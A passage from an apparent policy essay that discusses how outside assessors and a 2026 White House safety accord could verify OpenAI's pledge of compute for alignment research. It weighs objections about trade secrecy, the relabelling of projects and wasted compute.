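*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's terms, which let the assessors see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible. An assessor might easily hear from them that a team was short of chips. But Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Even that disclosure would have been an improvement in May 2024, when the public had only Leike's brief complaint and anonymous accounts of the shortage, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

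NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agreed, though he welcomed the choice of assessors. As in 2023, OpenAI had made a broad promise and then done something narrower. This time critics could point to the difference within two days, because OpenAI and the assessors had published their terms.

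*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by the research organisation GovAI, recommends a more demanding arrangement, with continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least every quarter. OpenAI has set its compute budgets quarterly, so an assessor on that schedule could check each one. But resources are not among GovAI's three priorities, which are monitoring AI agents, the security controls on those agents and model alignment.

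OpenAI could have the assessors check compute without creating a new programme. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the company's September guidance defined a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test, with its assumptions and limits stated. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is managing a risk adequately, and OpenAI wants assessors to check whether its teams followed the conditions in the safety case. If one condition were a minimum amount of compute for alignment research, the assessors would have to look at the compute budget.

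OpenAI and five other companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House in September 2026. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) described it as having four layers: controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies have agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and none of the published deadlines concerns resources.

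Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that under the accord the companies' boards would independently review the auditors' reports, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). If OpenAI hires its auditor on time, about six months of the 2023 pledge will remain. OpenAI could ask the auditor to calculate how much of the 20% it has supplied.

### Secrecy, relabelling and waste

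A company may reasonably object that rivals could learn from its chip allocation when it is training a new model and how large that model is. This is a good argument against publishing weekly figures for each project, but a much weaker one against publishing one total a year, several months late, especially since OpenAI has already disclosed the power capacity of all its machines. The auditor could see the details and publish only a conclusion. California's law sensibly lets a developer remove trade secrets from its published framework, but requires it to describe what kind of information it removed and why, and to keep the full version for five years.

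Relabelling is harder to prevent. Some experiments serve both a product and alignment research, and managers who are short of their target will be tempted to count them entirely as alignment research. Tax authorities have the same difficulty. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found that some firms relabelled other expenses as research to reach the threshold for a tax cut.

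An auditor could reduce the problem by making teams classify their projects before running them and then checking a sample. But a strict definition may discourage useful alignment research on current models. OpenAI could report two figures, one for work aimed only at much more capable systems and one that also included mixed projects, so readers could judge the difference.

The most serious objection is that a compute target could encourage waste, because it measures how much compute researchers use rather than what they learn. Anthropic's automated researchers made great progress on the weak-to-strong problem for about $18,000. A team that got the same result with ten times as much compute would have contributed ten times as much towards a target, while a team that made its methods more efficient would appear to be doing less for safety.

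The pledge could avoid most of this by counting compute that the budget holder can call on, whether or not the team uses it. The holder could lend spare chips to other teams and recall them with a few weeks' notice. OpenAI's August figures suggest that few chips would sit idle, since other models took up, within a week, most of the GPUs that Astra lost. Under this rule, the Superalignment team could have lent out much of its share in 2023 and recalled it when the team was ready to train a larger autoencoder.
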